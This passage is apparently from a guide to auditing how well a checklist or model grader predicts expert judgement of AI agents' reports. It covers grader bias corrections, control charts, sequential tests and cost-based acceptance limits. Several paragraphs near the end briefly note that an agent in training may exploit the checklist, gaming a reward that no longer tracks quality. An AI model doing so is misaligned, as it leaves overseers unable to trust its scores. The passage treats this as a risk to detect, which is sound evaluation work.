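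Prediction-powered inference helps less with the false acceptance rate. Every accepted report has passed, so passing can't distinguish the bad accepted reports from the good ones. Only differences among passing scores can help, and these usually correlate more weakly with quality because their range is so narrow. For a release decision, counting the faults in a random sample of accepted reports is simpler.

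### Using it with model graders

A model grader that agrees well with people can still produce false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between two equally good conditions. When researchers test a grader's raw scores, the risk of a false positive is often highest where its agreement with people is "almost perfect". A consistent grader adds little random error, so even a small bias towards one condition looks like a real difference. In one case, about 37% of the simulated tests were false positives, instead of the intended 5%, even though the grader's yes-or-no verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

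In another of Arawjo's simulations, where the true effect was known, a new prompt made an agent's feedback 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale but also shorter, and the grader preferred long answers. The raw scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, which looked like no effect. A correction based on 15 human-rated items per condition brought the estimate to 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, and it worked without anyone having to identify length as the problem.

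Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human ratings per condition. A grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. These thresholds concern how many readings the grader saves. A ρ² of 0.4 is a correlation of only 0.63, which is too low to safely accept work on the grader's score alone. People should adjust the grader's prompt using data other than the audited reports.

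When the aim is to compare two agents, the saving in human ratings depends instead on the correlation between their differences in score and their differences in human rating on the same tasks. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the saving is about the square of this correlation. They tested the method on six machine translation datasets. Intervals based only on one model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. The corrected intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. With few human ratings, however, the standard test gave too many false positives, and a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable.

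*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge gives right-or-wrong verdicts and is no more accurate at the task than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. The newest agents, where companies most want to save expert time, are also the most likely to be better than the grader. A rubric may get around the limit if it gives the grader information the agent lacked, such as the correct size of the Polish market.

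*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes the choice of what to rate doesn't depend on earlier ratings. If the manager sends experts more work from whichever agent is ahead, the simple formulas no longer apply. The manager should then choose the sample in advance or use a method built for adaptive sampling.

### Watching the criterion over time

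Suppose the manager audits 50 accepted reports every month and tests each time, at the 5% level, whether the false acceptance rate has risen above its usual 10%. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. People will start to ignore the alarms after two or three false ones.

A control chart, which factories use to monitor production, sets a stricter limit. The manager plots each month's rate and investigates only if it is more than three standard errors above the usual level:

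0.10 + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90/50) = 22.7%

The chart signals an alarm when 12 or more of the 50 reports audited in a month are bad. The chance of a false alarm is about 4% a year, but the chart reacts slowly. If the true rate of bad reports doubles to 20%, each month's audit has only a 29% chance of triggering an alarm, so detection takes three and a half months on average.

A sequential test adds up the evidence across months. One version works like a series of bets. The manager starts with an imaginary $1, doubles it for each bad report in the audit, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each good one. If 10% of accepted reports are bad, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the manager checks. If 20% of accepted reports are bad from the start, the money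 reaches $20 after roughly 70 audited reports, compared with about 170 for the control chart.

The test takes much longer to detect a rise in the fault rate that comes later, because after six good months the money has shrunk to almost nothing and has to grow back first. The manager can restart the test at every planned change, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm. The manager can also use a cumulative sum chart, in which the money never falls below its starting value. The chart reacts quickly at any time but will eventually raise a false alarm.

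*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared these approaches for detecting a change in a model grader, using an anchor set with fixed human ratings. The common practice of running an ordinary test on the most recent results every time a new one arrives raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed. A Page–Hinkley cumulative chart, with a limit tuned on separate data, raised false alarms in only 8% but also detected a real change of model version in only 8%. The betting test raised false alarms in 3% and detected the change in 97%, though it typically needed about 500 outputs.

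When the company changes the agent model, prompt, grader or training target, it should run a new audit before relying on the checklist again, because regular monitoring is too slow for a change it already knows about. Upgrades need an audit too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that upgrading a model judge does not improve its reliability uniformly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops. After a change to the agent or its training, experts also have to read new outputs.

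### Setting the limit before the audit

The rest of this section is a reasoned proposal for acting on an audit, not an established standard. Thresholds in published guidance are often round numbers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), for example, suggests an alert when a judge's results on fixed cases move more than 5% from their baseline, and a formal review when people override more than 15% of its verdicts. Limits like these are better than none, but the right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

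For accepted work, a simple rule compares the cost of an expert reading with the loss from accepting a report that the expert would have rejected. Accepting without a reading is cheaper as long as

false acceptance rate < cost of a reading / loss from a bad acceptance

If the report is an internal draft and a bad one wastes $300 of someone's time, the limit is 86/300, or 29%. If a bad report costs $2,000, the limit is 4.3%, and 69 clean readings would be enough to support it. If the board will base an investment on the report and a bad one costs $50,000, the limit is 0.17%. Demonstrating that would take about 1,740 clean readings, more than any affordable audit could include, so the checklist alone isn't enough and an expert should read every such report.

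The manager should write down the limit before seeing any ratings, then compare it with the whole interval from the audit. Suppose experts reject 6 of 100 accepted reports, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. The checklist passes if the limit is 29%, since the whole interval is below it, and fails if the limit is 1%, since the whole interval is above it. A limit of 4.3% falls inside the interval, so the audit hasn't settled the question, and experts should keep reading every report until more data settle it. Treating an unclear result as a pass would reward small audits, which are less likely to show a problem.

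### A different test for each use

Each use of the checklist needs its own audit.

| Use | What experts read | Reason to keep the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum check before an expert reading | A random sample of rejected outputs | Few rejected outputs are good |
| Ranking drafts or agents | Pairs of outputs for the same task, including many with close scores | Experts clearly prefer the higher-scoring output more than half the time |
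| Release without a further reading | A random sample of the current agent's accepted outputs | The whole interval for the false acceptance rate is below the limit |
| Training reward | Outputs for the same tasks from before, during and after training | Quality rises with the score and hasn't started to fall |

A minimum check only has to avoid rejecting too much good work, because experts will read whatever passes. If losing a good report costs $300 and an expert reading costs $86, rejecting reports unread saves money as long as fewer than 29% of them are good. In the stratified example, experts found 5 good reports among the 50 that failed the checklist, with an interval of about 3% to 22%, so the checklist works as a minimum check. But they rejected 15 of the 50 that passed, with an interval of about 18% to 45%, which is far above the 4.3% limit for releasing reports unread when a bad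 one costs $2,000.

If the checklist is used to rank outputs, the manager needs to know how often experts prefer the higher-scoring one. If the true figure is 70%, about 47 pairs with a clear preference give an 80% chance of showing that the checklist does better than random guessing. If it is 60%, the same chance requires 194 pairs. The pairs should resemble the choices the company makes, which are often between drafts of similar quality. Doing better than random guessing is a low standard, so the company should also check that the better choices are worth the extra drafting and grading.

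Using the checklist for training requires the most evidence, because training can break the link between checklist scores and expert-judged quality that the audit has just confirmed. If the difference between expert ratings of two agent versions on the same task has a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 5 points requires about 71 tasks, or 142 expert readings, at a cost of roughly $12,200. Checklist scores may not reduce the number of readings much, because they help only if differences in score correlate with differences in quality, and that correlation may not hold once the agent is exploiting the checklist.

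The developer should decide beforehand how large a drop in quality will end the training run and how often experts will check for one. Signs that take less effort to collect, such as a growing gap between the training grader and a reference judge, can trigger an extra check but shouldn't replace a planned one. The expert ratings also must not be used in the reward. If the developer turns complaints from the audit into new rubric items, those items become part of the training target, and the next audit needs experts who judge the work as a whole.

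### Keep, narrow, repair or drop

When an audit goes badly, the company first needs to use its anchor set to rule out a change in the experts or the grader. If neither explains the result, the manager has several options.

The manager is right to keep the criterion when the interval is on the safe side of the limit. The manager then continues small random audits and schedules a full audit for the next time the agent changes.

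Narrowing a criterion means keeping it only where it still works. In the stratified example, the company can keep using the checklist to reject poor reports but should stop using it to release good ones. It could also limit the checklist to certain types of work, such as reports on markets with reliable public sales figures. If the manager splits one audit into ten types of report and keeps the checklist for the three with the best results, some of those results will be due to luck, so the next audit should sample those three types again.

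Repair makes sense when the experts' reasons point to a specific fault. If the grader gave undeserved credit, the company can change the grader or reword the item. If most of the bad reports have a wrong market estimate, the market estimate item should become a gate. The repaired checklist then has to pass an audit of new reports. The manager should limit the number of attempts in advance, because if useless repairs have a 5% chance of passing each audit, the chance of at least one pass in ten audits is about 40%.

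The company should drop the criterion if experts reject passing and failing reports about equally often, or if attempts to repair it have failed. Until there is a replacement, experts should read the work or the company should stop delegating it. An agent still in training needs a new reward before training continues, because further training would optimize it for a score that no longer predicts quality.

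Some companies should drop a criterion even if it works, because proving that it works takes too many expert audits. If a company gets 80 reports a month and audits 59 of them, the criterion spares its experts only 21. Unless the company can pool several months of reports from an unchanged agent, it might as well have an expert read all 80.
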